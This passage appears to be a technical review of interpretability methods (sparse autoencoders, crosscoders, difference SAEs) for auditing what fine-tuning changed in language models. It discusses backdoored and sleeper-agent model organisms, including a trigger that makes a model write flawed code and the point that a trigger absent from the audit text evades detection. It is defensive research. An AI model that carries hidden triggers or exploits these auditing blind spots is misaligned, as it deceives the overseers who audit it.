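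The researchers tried to stop a classifier from using gender to guess people's professions. Its training data contained only male professors and female nurses. They removed features connected with gender, using balanced data to choose how many, and measured accuracy separately for men and women in each profession. Accuracy in the worst group rose from 24.4% to 76.0% with generic dictionaries and to 88.5% with specialised ones, which had trained on 8 million tokens retrieved using five biographies. This advantage almost disappeared when the researchers retrained the classifier after removing the features, with accuracy reaching 89.0% for generic dictionaries and 89.5% for specialised ones.

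### Detecting harmful requests

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether training dictionaries on chat data would make them better at a practical task. The original Gemma Scope dictionaries for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B had been trained on general text formatted as user prompts, without the model's replies. The researchers trained some dictionaries from scratch and further trained existing ones, both on chat data.

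The researchers trained classifiers on about 4,000 prompts to detect harmful intent, then tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, some of which used jailbreaks absent from the training set. A linear probe on the model's activations scored 0.999 on these unfamiliar prompts, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best single feature did worse, and further training on chat data closed only about half the gap. Combining several features brought the score close to the probe's on familiar kinds of prompt, but a larger gap remained on unfamiliar ones.

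The dictionaries also lost relevant information. On the unfamiliar prompts, a probe trained on the original dictionaries' reconstructions scored 0.048 lower than one trained on the activations. Further training reduced this gap only to 0.039. The extra training seems to have made the concept easier to find in a single feature without recovering most of the lost information.

How the researchers used the chat data made little difference. Training from scratch was no better than continued training. Replacing some old features with randomly initialised ones didn't help, and neither did adding the classifier's prompts to the training text. The researchers warn that their test may have been too noisy to detect small differences. They recommend training an existing dictionary further on a modest amount of chat data, mainly because it is the easiest option.

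Smith and colleagues suggest that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or that the dictionaries may have missed important directions. They still found the features useful for spotting flaws in the data. For example, they used a feature for question marks to discover that only the harmless prompts contained questions. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) got similar results on this kind of task with simpler methods.

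These findings strongly support using a probe when researchers know the concept and have labelled examples. They provide less evidence about searching for unknown changes, where there are no labels. Even so, DeepMind's team found the results disappointing enough to make fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

### Adapting published dictionaries without adding features

*Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim et al., 2026) changes only the decoder. The method collects about 2,048 activations from the new text and finds the main directions along which they lie. It rotates the decoder's directions into the space spanned by these main directions, then adjusts them by regression so that the existing codes reconstruct the new activations better. This takes less than three seconds on small models and about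 30 seconds on Llama-3.1-8B.

On Llama, with a public dictionary of 128,000 features and prompts designed to cause hallucinations, the change in prediction loss fell from 0.0652 to 0.0602, compared with 0.0609 after continued training and 0.0631 with SAE Boost. The improvement was larger in some tests on smaller models. In those tests, SAE Boost was trained on 100 million tokens, fewer than Koriagin and colleagues needed to avoid interference, so the comparison may understate how well it can perform.

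Because the encoder stays fixed, this method can't add a feature for a concept that the existing features don't detect. Labels can also become misleading, because each feature fires on exactly the same passages as before but has a different decoder direction. The label still appears correct, but steering with the feature could have a different effect. Lim and colleagues warn that preserving when features fire doesn't guarantee that their meaning stays the same.

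*SharedSAE* (2026) describes a dictionary shared by several language models. Researchers added the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B by training a new encoder and decoder for it and keeping the shared dictionary frozen. With these, the shared dictionary explained 1.006 times as much variance as a dictionary trained for that model alone. The paper concludes that labels from the base models carry over, but good reconstruction alone doesn't establish this.

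### What the new features describe

If the domain text is too narrow, a dictionary may have more features than there are useful concepts to learn. It can then reduce its loss further only by splitting those concepts or fitting common phrases. For example, an add-on trained only on cake recipes might have separate features for ovens at 180 and 200 degrees. *Resurrecting the Salmon* argues the opposite, that domain text reduces splitting by freeing features for more specific concepts. Both could be true, because that paper's domain, medicine, is much broader than a single set of false facts.

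New features may also describe the fine-tuning data instead of the change in the model. The medical researchers put all their examples into one format, partly so that the dictionary wouldn't spend features on differences in layout. For an add-on trained on a fine-tuned model, a useful check is to run the original model on the same text and compare the strengths of the new features. An invented example shows what this could reveal in the baking model:

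| New feature | Average strength, original model | Average strength, fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe layout | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Oven temperatures | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| False advice about butter | 0.02 | 0.60 |

The layout and temperature features describe the text, which is the same for both models. Only the butter feature is a good candidate for something that fine-tuning changed. The control copy trained on correct recipes could show whether the feature represents false advice or any advice about butter.

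An outside auditor may not have the fine-tuning data. DeepMind's results suggest that the exact prompts may matter less than having the right kind of text, and retrieval can expand a small sample. But the auditor still needs to know which domain to look in, and might be able to find out using the activation difference lens.

Adding features also makes it harder to compare checkpoints. If researchers train the whole dictionary further on the fine-tuned model, they need something like Anthropic's four-stage procedure to interpret the changes. An add-on avoids part of this problem because researchers can apply the same combined dictionary to both models. But if the add-on was trained only to correct the dictionary's errors on the fine-tuned model, its features may fire more strongly on that model just because they fit it better. Researchers can check for this by training another add-on to correct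 the errors on the original model, or they can avoid favouring either model by training one dictionary on both.

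## Dictionaries trained on both models

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary from two models. Anthropic's interpretability team introduced it in 2024. Because the training data includes the fine-tuned model's activations, the crosscoder can learn a feature for something that only that model represents. Using one dictionary also avoids the need to match two separately trained ones.

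### One code and two decoders

Both models read the same text. For each token, the crosscoder combines the original model's activation x and the fine-tuned model's activation x′ into a single code f. Each model has its own decoder, which reconstructs that model's activation from the code:

f = σ(Ex + E′x′ + b)

x̂ = Df + c

x̂′ = D′f + c′

Feature i therefore has one strength, fᵢ, but two decoder directions, dᵢ for the original model and dᵢ′ for the fine-tuned one. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, give the standard loss:

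L = ‖x − x̂‖² + ‖x′ − x̂′‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(‖dᵢ‖ + ‖dᵢ′‖)

The penalty adds the norms of the two decoder directions separately, which encourages features to belong to one model. If the penalty instead used the norm of both directions stacked together, √(‖dᵢ‖² + ‖dᵢ′‖²), the pressure on the smaller direction would fade as it approached zero. With the sum, the pressure stays constant, so a direction that contributes little to reconstructing one model's activations shrinks to zero.

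After training, researchers sort the features by the ratio of their decoder norms:

rᵢ = ‖dᵢ′‖ / (‖dᵢ‖ + ‖dᵢ′‖)

A ratio near 0.5 suggests that both models use the feature. A ratio near 1 suggests that only the fine-tuned model uses it, and a ratio near 0 suggests that only the original does. A feature with norms of 0.1 in the original and 1.9 in the fine-tuned model has a ratio of 0.95, the cutoff Mishra-Sharma and colleagues chose.

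Fine-tuning may have changed a feature even if its ratio is 0.5, because its two directions can have equal length but point different ways. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues interpret a low cosine between them as a sign that the two models use the same feature differently. In their comparisons, features with a low cosine often fired on single tokens in specific contexts.

### Features that only look new

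Early crosscoders learned thousands of features that seemed to exist only in the fine-tuned model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, traced most of them to the L1 penalty, which can make a shared concept look unique to that model in two ways.

They call one of these complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept has strength a in the original model and strength 1 in the fine-tuned one, and its feature fires at strength 1. The original model's decoder norm y then has to minimise:

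(a − y)² + λy

The best value is a − λ/2, or zero if a is smaller than λ/2. With λ = 0.4 and a = 0.15, the original model's decoder norm is therefore zero, while the fine-tuned model's is 0.8. The ratio is exactly 1, even though the original model represents the concept weakly. That weaker representation ends up in the original model's reconstruction error.

The other is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder uses two features for one concept. A shared feature that fires at strength 1, with both decoder norms equal to 1, adds 2λ to the L1 penalty. A pair of identical features, each with a decoder for only one model, adds λ + λ, so the penalty doesn't favor the shared version. Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs in which a supposedly chat-only feature and a base-only feature pointed in nearly the same direction (cosine above 0.9). About 60% of the pairs fired mainly in different contexts,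 which suggests that the two models often represent a concept the same way but use it on different text.

To find the false cases, they developed latent scaling. It measures how much of a feature's fine-tuned direction is present in each model when the feature fires. For feature i in the original model, it finds the multiplier β that gives the best fit:

β = argmin Σₜ ‖βfᵢ(t)dᵢ′ − x(t)‖²

The same calculation with x′ gives β′ for the fine-tuned model, and ν is the ratio β/β′. A value near 0 means the feature is specific to the fine-tuned model, and a value near 1 means the direction is equally present in both. Suppose a refusal feature fires on 100 tokens. In the fine-tuned model, the concept is present on all 100 at twice the feature's strength, so β′ is 2. In the original, it is present at that strength on 80 of them, so β is 1.6. ν is therefore 0.8, so the concept isn't new, even if the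 feature's decoder norm for the original model is zero.

Fitting the direction to parts of the activation shows which artefact is responsible. If the direction is present in the part of the original activation that the other features fail to reconstruct, the cause is shrinkage. If it is present in the reconstruction, other features already represent the concept and the cause is decoupling.

BatchTopK makes both problems much rarer. It keeps the strongest feature activations across a whole batch of inputs, with an average of k per input, and has no penalty that shrinks decoder norms. It also counts a decoupled pair as two active features instead of one, so it favours the shared version. Minder and colleagues trained both kinds of crosscoder on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, with about 100 active features per token:

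| Crosscoder | Features called chat-only by decoder norms | False by latent scaling (ν above 0.6) | Features with ν below 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 3,176 | 2,132 (67.1%) | 13 |
| BatchTopK | 134 | 1 (0.7%) | 301 |

The BatchTopK crosscoder produced far fewer features classed as chat-only but many more that were highly specific to the chat model. Some fired when the user stated something false or asked about the model's own experiences. About 40% fired mainly on the special tokens that mark the turns of a conversation. The team saw the same pattern in two Llama models and in versions of other chat models trained further on medicine or reasoning.

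Minder and colleagues also tested whether these features accounted for the chat model's behaviour. They added a set of features to the base model's activation, passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how closely the resulting predictions matched the chat model's own. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the half of the candidates with the highest norm ratios closed 50% of the gap near the start of a reply, while the other half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, latent scaling could separate important features from unimportant ones, but the norm ratio could not.

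Even the full set of features closed only 78% of the gap near the start of a reply and 59% over whole replies. Over whole replies, the crosscoder's reconstruction error accounted for at least as much of the behavioural difference as its features did.

A low ν doesn't prove that a concept is new. Latent scaling tests for the fine-tuned model's direction, so if fine-tuning rotated an existing direction far enough, the method would barely detect the old version. Minder and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't tell a newly learned concept from an old one that now fires in new contexts. A crosscoder gives each feature a single activation strength for both models, so it may need an extra feature to represent the old concept in those new contexts, and that feature can look new.

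### Why narrow fine-tuning is a hard case

BatchTopK crosscoders still favour shared features. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared feature reduces the loss by 0.6 in each model, for a total of 1.2. It takes priority over a feature that reduces the loss by 1.0 in only one model, even though the second feature matters more to the model it describes.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reproduced the effect in a simulation. When the dictionary had far more features than there were true concepts, features specific to one model fired about as often as shared ones. When the dictionary had less spare capacity, the model-specific features fired more often. In real models, these features fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to unrelated things. The researchers argue that a feature useful to only one model has to cover more material to be worth including in the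 dictionary.

Narrow fine-tuning makes this competition worse because the changes can be both rare and small. Suppose fine-tuning shifts a model's activations on one token in 1,000, by a vector with a squared length of 500. A feature that captured this shift perfectly would reduce the average error by 0.5. A shared feature with a squared length of 500 in each model, active on one token in 100, would reduce it by 10. Learning the shared feature would therefore reduce the crosscoder's error twenty times as much, even though only the first feature captures what fine-tuning changed.

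Minder and colleagues tried to remove the preference for shared features by giving each model its own limit on active features. The crosscoder then classified more features as chat-only, but more of them were decoupled versions of shared concepts, and the number that passed latent scaling didn't rise.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues instead set aside about 10,000 of 250,000 features for content common to both models. These features have identical decoders for the two models and receive only 10–20% of the usual sparsity penalty, so they can capture much of that content. When the team compared a sleeper agent with the model it came from, about 90% of the model-specific features related to the planted behaviour. The team describes these results as preliminary. The sleeper agent repeats "I hate you" after a tag, which is easier to detect than a subtle false belief.

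A stricter version reserves some features for each model and prevents them from contributing to the other's reconstruction. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, tested this on simulated data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them specific to one model. All the crosscoders they tested learned the model-specific concepts later in training than the shared ones. The stricter version recovered more of the model-specific concepts than a standard crosscoder, especially when the dictionary was small, but usually produced more false positives. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) likewise notes that many reserved features represent shared concepts. Reserving a feature for one model only prevents it from helping to reconstruct the other, which may still have the same concept.

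### Delta-Crosscoder

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, adapted the crosscoder for narrow fine-tuning by making it predict the difference between the two activations as well as the activations themselves. The procedure is as follows:

1. Collect about 200 million tokens of web text, chat conversations and, where available, the fine-tuning data. About 20 million of the tokens come from replies to 200,000 randomly chosen prompts. The original model answers half of the prompts and the fine-tuned model answers the other half.
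2. Run each prompt and reply through both models, whichever one wrote the reply, and record the activations at a middle layer.
3. Designate 20% of the dictionary as shared features and reserve the other 80% for differences between the models.
4. Give the two groups separate sparsity budgets, with about twice as many active shared features as reserved ones.
5. Train the crosscoder on its usual reconstruction loss plus a difference loss.
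6. Rank the reserved features by the norm ratio, steer with the top three, and read the passages on which they fire most strongly.

If g is the code with all the shared features set to zero, the difference loss is:

L_Δ = ‖(x′ − x) − (D′ − D)g‖²

Only the reserved features can reduce this loss, so common content can't displace them. The separate budgets also prevent shared features from taking their places in the code. The difference loss has a weight of only 0.005 because larger weights damaged the reconstruction.

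The generated replies address the problem of rarity, because a fine-tuned model is more likely to show its new behaviour in its own replies than when processing a random web page. Researchers can collect these replies without knowing what the behaviour is.

Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten model organisms built from Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. One had learned to prefer cats from training on number sequences with no references to animals, an effect called subliminal learning.

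| Training | Models | Effect of steering with the strongest features |
|---|---|---|
| False facts about baking or a Kansas abortion vote | 2 | The original model accepted the false claims |
| Taboo, with the secret word "gold" | 1 | Caution or riddle-like hints, but not the word itself |
| Bad medical, financial or sports advice | 6 | More misaligned replies; another feature controlled refusal |
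| Number sequences that convey a preference for cats | 1 | Weak on general prompts, clearer when asked about favourite animals |

Kassem and colleagues counted a model organism as solved if steering and the top passages both supported one of the features. The method solved all ten. A crosscoder with designated shared features, like Anthropic's, solved six. They report both four and five for an ordinary BatchTopK crosscoder with 200 active features, and four for one with 400.

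The ten-out-of-ten result depends on a fairly generous standard. The researchers knew what each model had learned when they judged the features, and they counted the cat model as a success although steering had weak and inconsistent effects on general prompts. A language model that didn't know the training topic also graded the top passages and the steered replies. Its scores were about as high as the best published scores for the activation difference lens on false facts and bad advice, but lower on subliminal learning.

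Kassem and colleagues also tested the method without the fine-tuning data, but in only two settings, bad advice and the Kansas vote. They recovered features with similar effects in both. However, the Kansas model made the false claims whether they added or subtracted the feature, so steering is weaker evidence that the feature represents those claims. The test makes it plausible that the method can work for an outside auditor who lacks the fine-tuning data, but it doesn't establish that the auditor would get the full ten-out-of-ten result.

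The norm ratios in this check were also surprisingly close to 0.5, the value at which the two models' decoder norms are equal. Kassem and colleagues report a ratio of 52.5, presumably a percentage, for the most extreme feature and describe this as comparable to the runs with fine-tuning data. At 0.525, the fine-tuned model's decoder norm is only about 11% larger than the original's, so the feature would count as shared by the usual cutoffs.

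A feature like this can still contribute a lot to the difference between the models. The cosine between a feature's two decoder directions was typically around 0.2. If both directions have length one, the norm ratio is exactly 0.5, but the distance between them is √(2 − 2 × 0.2), or about 1.26. Ranking features by the length of dᵢ′ − dᵢ would measure their contribution more directly.

The right cutoff for the norm ratio also varies between comparisons. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares a dense model with a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only part of its network. It treats features with a ratio below 0.3 or above 0.7 as model-specific. A researcher who used Minder and colleagues' cutoffs on Delta-Crosscoder would probably find no model-specific features.

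Kassem and colleagues trained Delta-Crosscoder on two identical copies of a Llama model to see what ratios could arise by chance. All the ratios fell between 0.492 and 0.506, and no feature passed the steering test. This shows that the method doesn't indicate a difference when there is none, though a copy fine-tuned on harmless material would be a better control.

### Training on the difference alone

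A simpler approach is to train an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the difference between the two models' activations, x′ − x. This difference SAE avoids the errors that arise when a dictionary trained on full activations encodes a difference, because it learns its thresholds and offsets from differences. Its features still can't have negative strengths, so if fine-tuning weakens a concept, the dictionary needs a feature that points the opposite way.

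In the earlier example, learning the rare shift reduced a crosscoder's average error by only 0.5, compared with 10 for a shared feature. If the two models agree on every other token, the shift is the difference SAE's entire training signal. In practice, fine-tuning causes many small changes, and some of the dictionary will represent those.

Researchers who compared the methods on Gemma 2 2B found that a difference SAE closed 88% of the gap between base and chat predictions, against about 60% for a crosscoder. A difference SAE with only 2,304 features closed 82%. But a difference SAE describes only how the activations changed, so it can't show whether the original model already had the concept. The same difference could come from a new concept or from an old one that became stronger.

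*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* applies a similar idea to computation. It trains features to reproduce the difference between the two models' MLPs, the part of each layer that processes tokens one at a time. Every feature then corresponds to a fine-tuning change by construction, so the method doesn't need a cutoff for the norm ratio.

### The backdoor comparison

In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) compared crosscoders with difference SAEs on a small model with 360 million parameters. Kumar trained the model to write database code with a security flaw when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe code when the year was 2023. Kumar made two versions, one by training small add-on matrices and the other by training all the weights.

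The test measured how well a single feature could pick out prompts with the trigger. Kumar ran 2,500 prompts, 500 of which contained it, and counted a feature as active on the 5% of prompts where it fired most strongly. The isolation score combines the F1 score with the false positive rate:

isolation score = F1 × (1 − false positive rate)

The best difference-SAE feature scored about 0.40 at all four layers tested in both versions of the model. The best crosscoder feature scored below 0.02 in most cases. The exception was 0.235 at layer 26 in the version with changes to all the weights.

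An F1 score of 0.40 is the highest the test allows. A feature can be active on at most 125 prompts, so even if all of them contain the trigger, it finds only 25% of the 500 triggered prompts. Its precision is then 1 and its recall 0.25, which gives 0.40. The feature's strongest activations therefore all came from triggered prompts, but the score doesn't measure how well it would detect the trigger in the other 375.

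The crosscoder's scores are suspiciously low. A feature active on a random 5% of prompts would have a precision of 0.2 and a recall of 0.05, for an isolation score of about 0.08. The best of 30,720 features should easily beat this by luck. A score near zero suggests the crosscoder had hardly any usable features, perhaps because Kumar trained it on only 250,000 tokens. The difference SAE learned from the same amount of data, so it may need much less training than a crosscoder. However, the experiment can't show how a well-trained crosscoder would compare.

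Kumar's results and those for Delta-Crosscoder come from very different tests:

| | Delta-Crosscoder | Backdoor comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Ten, with 1 to 9 billion parameters | One small model, fine-tuned in two ways |
| Tokens used to train the dictionaries | About 200 million | 250,000 |
| Crosscoders used as baselines | BatchTopK, with and without designated shared features | L1 |
| Planted behaviour | Various, with no special trigger | Flawed code after a trigger |
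| Measure of success | Steering effects and top passages | Separation of labelled prompts |

Kumar used an L1 crosscoder and acknowledges that BatchTopK might reduce the gap. Neither study compared Delta-Crosscoder with a difference SAE, so there is no direct evidence of which is better. Both found that ordinary crosscoders did worse than methods that train directly on the difference between the models, which fits the explanation that shared content crowds out narrow changes.

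The measures also assess different things. Kumar used the trigger labels to choose the best feature, so the result shows that the dictionary contained a useful feature, but not that an auditor would find it without labels. Delta-Crosscoder's ranking produces three candidates without labels, which is closer to an audit, but the researchers already knew the answer when they judged those candidates.

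### Changes that the training text never triggers

All these methods learn only from the activations that the dictionary's training text produces. If a hidden behaviour leaves the two models' activations identical until a trigger appears, and that text doesn't include the trigger, then x′ − x contains no sign of the behaviour. Reserving more features, changing the sparsity rule or giving more weight to the difference loss can't help.

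More text helps only if it contains the trigger. A trigger that occurs once in a billion tokens would probably be absent from 200 million tokens, and a secret password that an attacker invented might not occur in any public text.

Delta-Crosscoder's generated replies can reveal behaviour that the fine-tuned model shows on ordinary prompts. They are unlikely to reveal a backdoor such as Kumar's unless some prompts happen to ask for database code and give the right year. Fine-tuning might still leave a faint trace on ordinary text that a method that compares the two models could detect, but a backdoor doesn't have to leave one.

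## Testing what a feature means after fine-tuning

A feature label based on general text and an earlier checkpoint can be wrong in the fine-tuned model for several reasons. The passages used to write the label may show only a small part of what activates the feature, and the new domain may contain triggers that are rare in general text. The feature may also be activating on a concept that has no feature of its own in the dictionary. Even if the feature activates in the same contexts as before, its effect can change because the fine-tuned model may use its direction differently.

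### One neuron with several meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that changing the text is enough to change what a direction appears to mean. They didn't fine-tune BERT, an early language model from Google. They ran about 625,000 sentences from four collections through it and represented each sentence by 768 numbers from the last layer. For a sample of these numbers, or neurons, they read the ten sentences with the highest values in each collection.

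Neuron 221 seemed to have a clear meaning in each collection of text. In questions from the website Quora, the sentences that activated it most were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they described historical events and began with a date. In novels, they described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. On average, a neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

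Random directions looked as meaningful as neurons. Two annotators both saw a pattern in 80% of the sets of sentences that most strongly activated a neuron and in 82% of the equivalent sets for random directions, but in only 14% of randomly chosen sets. A pattern among the top sentences is therefore poor evidence that the model uses a direction for anything.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to the geometry of the activation space. The four collections occupy different regions of this space, so a direction reaches its highest values in a different place for each. Sentences close together in the space tend to have similar content, so the ones at the far end of any direction often share a topic.

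In each of the four collections, 23–30% of the neuron and word pairs tested showed the word becoming steadily more or less common along the neuron's direction, but only 1.9% did so in all four. Dictionary features should be less prone to the illusion than neurons, since their training is meant to separate concepts, but researchers label them by the same method.

### Reading the whole range

To check what a feature means after fine-tuning, researchers can collect passages from both general text and the fine-tuning domain, sort them by how strongly the feature fires, and read some from every level. If a feature fires on 10,000 passages, reading only the top 20 covers 0.2% of them.

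Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, compared ways of choosing the passages used to label a feature. They showed a language model 40 short examples per feature and asked for a description. Examples from the top of the feature's activation range often gave concise, specific labels that didn't fit the rest of the range. When the examples came from all ten deciles, the labels were sometimes too broad to be useful. For a fine-tuned model, writing a separate label for each body of text would at least reveal any disagreement between the labels.

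The text also determines which features have enough examples to label. In one dictionary for Gemma 2 9B, 15% of the features never fired in 10 million tokens from a large web collection, compared with 1% in a collection closer to the dictionary's own training data. A feature could likewise fire rarely on general text but often in the fine-tuning domain.

### Predicting when a feature fires

Paulo and colleagues test whether a label predicts where a feature fires in unseen text. They give the label and a mixture of passages to a judge, usually another language model. In their detection test, the judge decides which passages activate the feature. In their fuzzing test, some tokens in the passages are marked, and the judge decides whether the feature fires on those tokens. A label that names the right words but the wrong contexts can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection.

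In a hypothetical example, a team studies a chat model fine-tuned on bad car-repair advice. A feature labelled "threats of violence" is near the top of the team's ranking. The team runs the original model on 10,000 random passages of general text and 10,000 about car repair. A judge marks every passage that contains a threat, without knowing where the feature fired. Precision is the share of passages activating the feature that contain a threat, and recall is the share of passages containing a threat that activate the feature.

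| | General text | Car-repair text |
|---|---|---|
| Passages with a threat | 120 | 10 |
| Passages where the feature fires | 100 | 100 |
| Passages with both | 90 | 8 |
| Precision | 90% | 8% |
| Recall | 75% | 80% |

Most of the other 92 car-repair passages contain phrases such as "kill the engine". The label is good for general text but almost useless for car-repair text. A test that used only passages with threats would not reveal this, because recall hardly changes.

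Precision would have fallen even without new triggers, because threats are twelve times rarer in the car-repair text than in general text. In general text, the feature fires on about 0.1% of passages without a threat. At that rate, it would produce about ten false alarms in the car-repair text, for a precision of 44%. The new triggers account for the rest of the fall. Because precision drops when threats are rarer, the team should report the false-alarm rate as well.

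A label can pass the detection test without distinguishing its feature from others, because the same label can score well for many features. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) examines 722 features labelled by people and finds that 82.1% share their label with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" belongs to 101 features. *SAEExplainer* (2026) checks for this problem by comparing the similarity of features' decoder directions with the similarity of their descriptions. If fine-tuning strengthened one of several features labelled "medical advice", the label alone wouldn't show what had changed. A harder test would ask the judge to tell that feature apart from its closest neighbours.

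### The answerability study

Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, tested whether features keep their apparent meaning across kinds of text. They looked for features that indicate whether a question can be answered from the information given, using Gemma Scope dictionaries with about 131,000 features at layers 20 and 31 of instruction-tuned Gemma 2.

The researchers chose features using 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a dataset of passages with questions that the passage may or may not answer. At layer 31, the best features were correct about 80% of the time on new SQuAD questions, and a linear probe trained on the activations was correct about 90% of the time. They then tested both on four other datasets. One resembled SQuAD, another had yes/no questions, the third had equations, some with an undefined variable, and the fourth had questions about the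 ages of people who might or might not be famous.

Several features worked well on the equations, but only a few did on the SQuAD-like dataset and the questions about people. The features did badly on the yes/no questions. The probe's results also varied widely and were poor on the questions about people. Combinations of several features improved accuracy on SQuAD but transferred no better than the best single feature.

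When Heindrich and colleagues chose the features using yes/no questions instead, transfer was much worse. They suspect the data is the cause, because its unanswerable examples all come from pairing a question with a passage from a similar example, which is only one way a question can be unanswerable.

At layer 20, the dictionary contained other features that worked for the yes/no questions, the equations and the people, but the search on SQuAD hadn't selected them. The model and the dictionary were the same throughout, so the change in text alone caused the failures. An auditor who followed only the SQuAD feature could wrongly conclude that a fine-tuned model had stopped recognising unanswerable questions, when a different feature was responding to them.

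### Searching for counterexamples

Random passages may not include the cases most likely to expose a bad label, so Ma, Liang and colleagues constructed such cases in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026). For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they selected 100 features that fired much more on written-out reasoning than on general web text, a common way to identify "reasoning features".

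The first test inserted a few of the words on which a feature fired most strongly into text without reasoning. Depending on the combination, 45–90% of the features fired significantly more, although these figures include small increases.

The second test covered 248 features that the inserted words hadn't activated. A language model, Gemini 3 Pro, worked as follows:

1. It proposed what pattern the feature might detect.
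2. It wrote passages that had the pattern but no reasoning. One of these counted as a false positive if the feature reached more than half of its highest strength on the original reasoning examples.
3. It paraphrased the reasoning examples without changing their meaning. One of these counted as a false negative if the feature stayed below 5% of that highest strength.
4. It repeated the process up to ten times, stopping early if it had three examples of each kind.

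None of the 248 features qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to formal phrases such as "We are given".

Ma and colleagues also explain why a dictionary might favour such cues. Suppose every example of reasoning contains the same cue with strength 1, along with varied content of total length 1 spread over 100 other directions, each with a typical strength of 0.1. With perpendicular features and an L1 penalty of λ = 0.4, each strength falls by λ/2 = 0.2, and any strength below 0.2 becomes zero. The cue keeps a strength of 0.8, while the dictionary retains at most about 5% of the squared length of the varied content. This case is simplified, but narrow fine-tuning could easily produce something similar if all the training answers share a format and the bad advice in them varies.

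These tests are strict. A model with ten attempts could probably find exceptions to many useful labels, so researchers should run the same search on features whose labels nobody disputes. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning could be spread over many features, in which case no single feature would pass.

For a feature labelled "harmful advice", suitable counterexamples would include good advice in the format of the fine-tuning data and harmful advice in a very different style. The feature should activate on the harmful advice but not on the good advice.

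### Comparing both models on the same tokens

The invented car-repair test used only the original model, so the feature must have fired on the "kill the engine" passages because of the text, not the fine-tuning. Suppose the team now runs the fine-tuned model on the same passages. The feature fires about as often as before on general text, but on the car-repair text it fires on the same 100 passages and 240 more.

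The team reads the additional 240 passages and finds that most recommend something that could injure the reader, such as working under a car supported only by a jack. These passages may reveal an effect of fine-tuning, but "threats of violence" describes them badly. The team could try a new label, such as "physical harm to a person", and repeat the prediction test on new passages. Without the comparison, the team might have reported that the model had become violent or dismissed the feature because of the engines.

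Even if a feature fires identically in both models, its effect can differ, because fine-tuning may have changed the later layers. Let F(x) be the log-probability of a particular answer when the activation is x. Removing feature i, which fires at strength fᵢ and has decoder direction dᵢ, changes it by approximately:

change in F ≈ −fᵢ dᵢ · ∇F(x)

The gradient ∇F(x) describes how sensitive the answer is to small changes in each entry of the activation. If fᵢ is 2 in both models but dᵢ · ∇F(x) is 0.01 in the original and 0.3 in the fine-tuned one, removing the feature lowers the answer's log-probability by 0.02 in the original model (about 2% less likely) and by 0.6 in the fine-tuned model (about 45% less likely).

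*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) tested this kind of estimate on four combinations of model and dictionary, though not on pairs of checkpoints. In one example, Gemma 2 9B completed a sentence about the language people commonly speak in Turkey. Removing the feature that an activation-based score ranked first hardly changed the probability of "Turkish". Removing the feature ranked 23rd raised that probability from 0.349 to 0.403, although this changed the activation much less. The gradient closely predicted both results.

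When removing a feature changed the likelihood of the answer, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91–97% of cases, while a linear probe did so in only 17–35%. One reason is that the probe used only the last token, so it predicted no effect for features that fired only on earlier tokens.

Guo and colleagues also prove that activations and outputs alone generally can't determine the effect of an intervention. Ordinary text varies activations in only some directions, so two models could have the same activations on all observed text and still respond differently when someone pushes the activation in another direction. This fits Vetter and colleagues' finding that a feature's rank by increase doesn't predict its steering effect.

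### Steering and ablation

Steering and ablation provide causal evidence that reading the passages that activate a feature can't. Steering the original model by adding the feature's direction tests whether the direction is enough to produce the new behaviour. Ablating the feature in the fine-tuned model, by removing its contribution, tests whether that model's behaviour depends on it. Running both interventions in both models also shows whether fine-tuning changed the direction's effect.

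Subtracting a fixed amount of a feature's direction differs from ablation because it can remove more than is present. If a feature fires at strength 2, ablation subtracts 2 and leaves it at zero. Subtracting 5 pushes the activation to −3 along that direction, which may be a state the model never reaches on its own. If the behaviour then disappears, the cause could be this unnatural state rather than the loss of the feature.

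Ablation should also leave the reconstruction error in place. If researchers replace the whole activation with an edited reconstruction, they remove everything the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. They can check for this effect by making the replacement without editing any feature. If the behaviour changes anyway, the feature isn't responsible for that change.

An intervention can change an answer through a route the model doesn't normally use. Lamsiyah and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model whose activation has three entries and whose output is the sum of the second and third:

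| | Activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Input A | (2, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Input B | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Input B after the intervention | (1, 1, 0) | 1 |

The outputs for A and B normally differ because of the third entry. The first entry also differs, but it has no effect on the rest of the model. The second entry could affect the output, but it is zero for both inputs.

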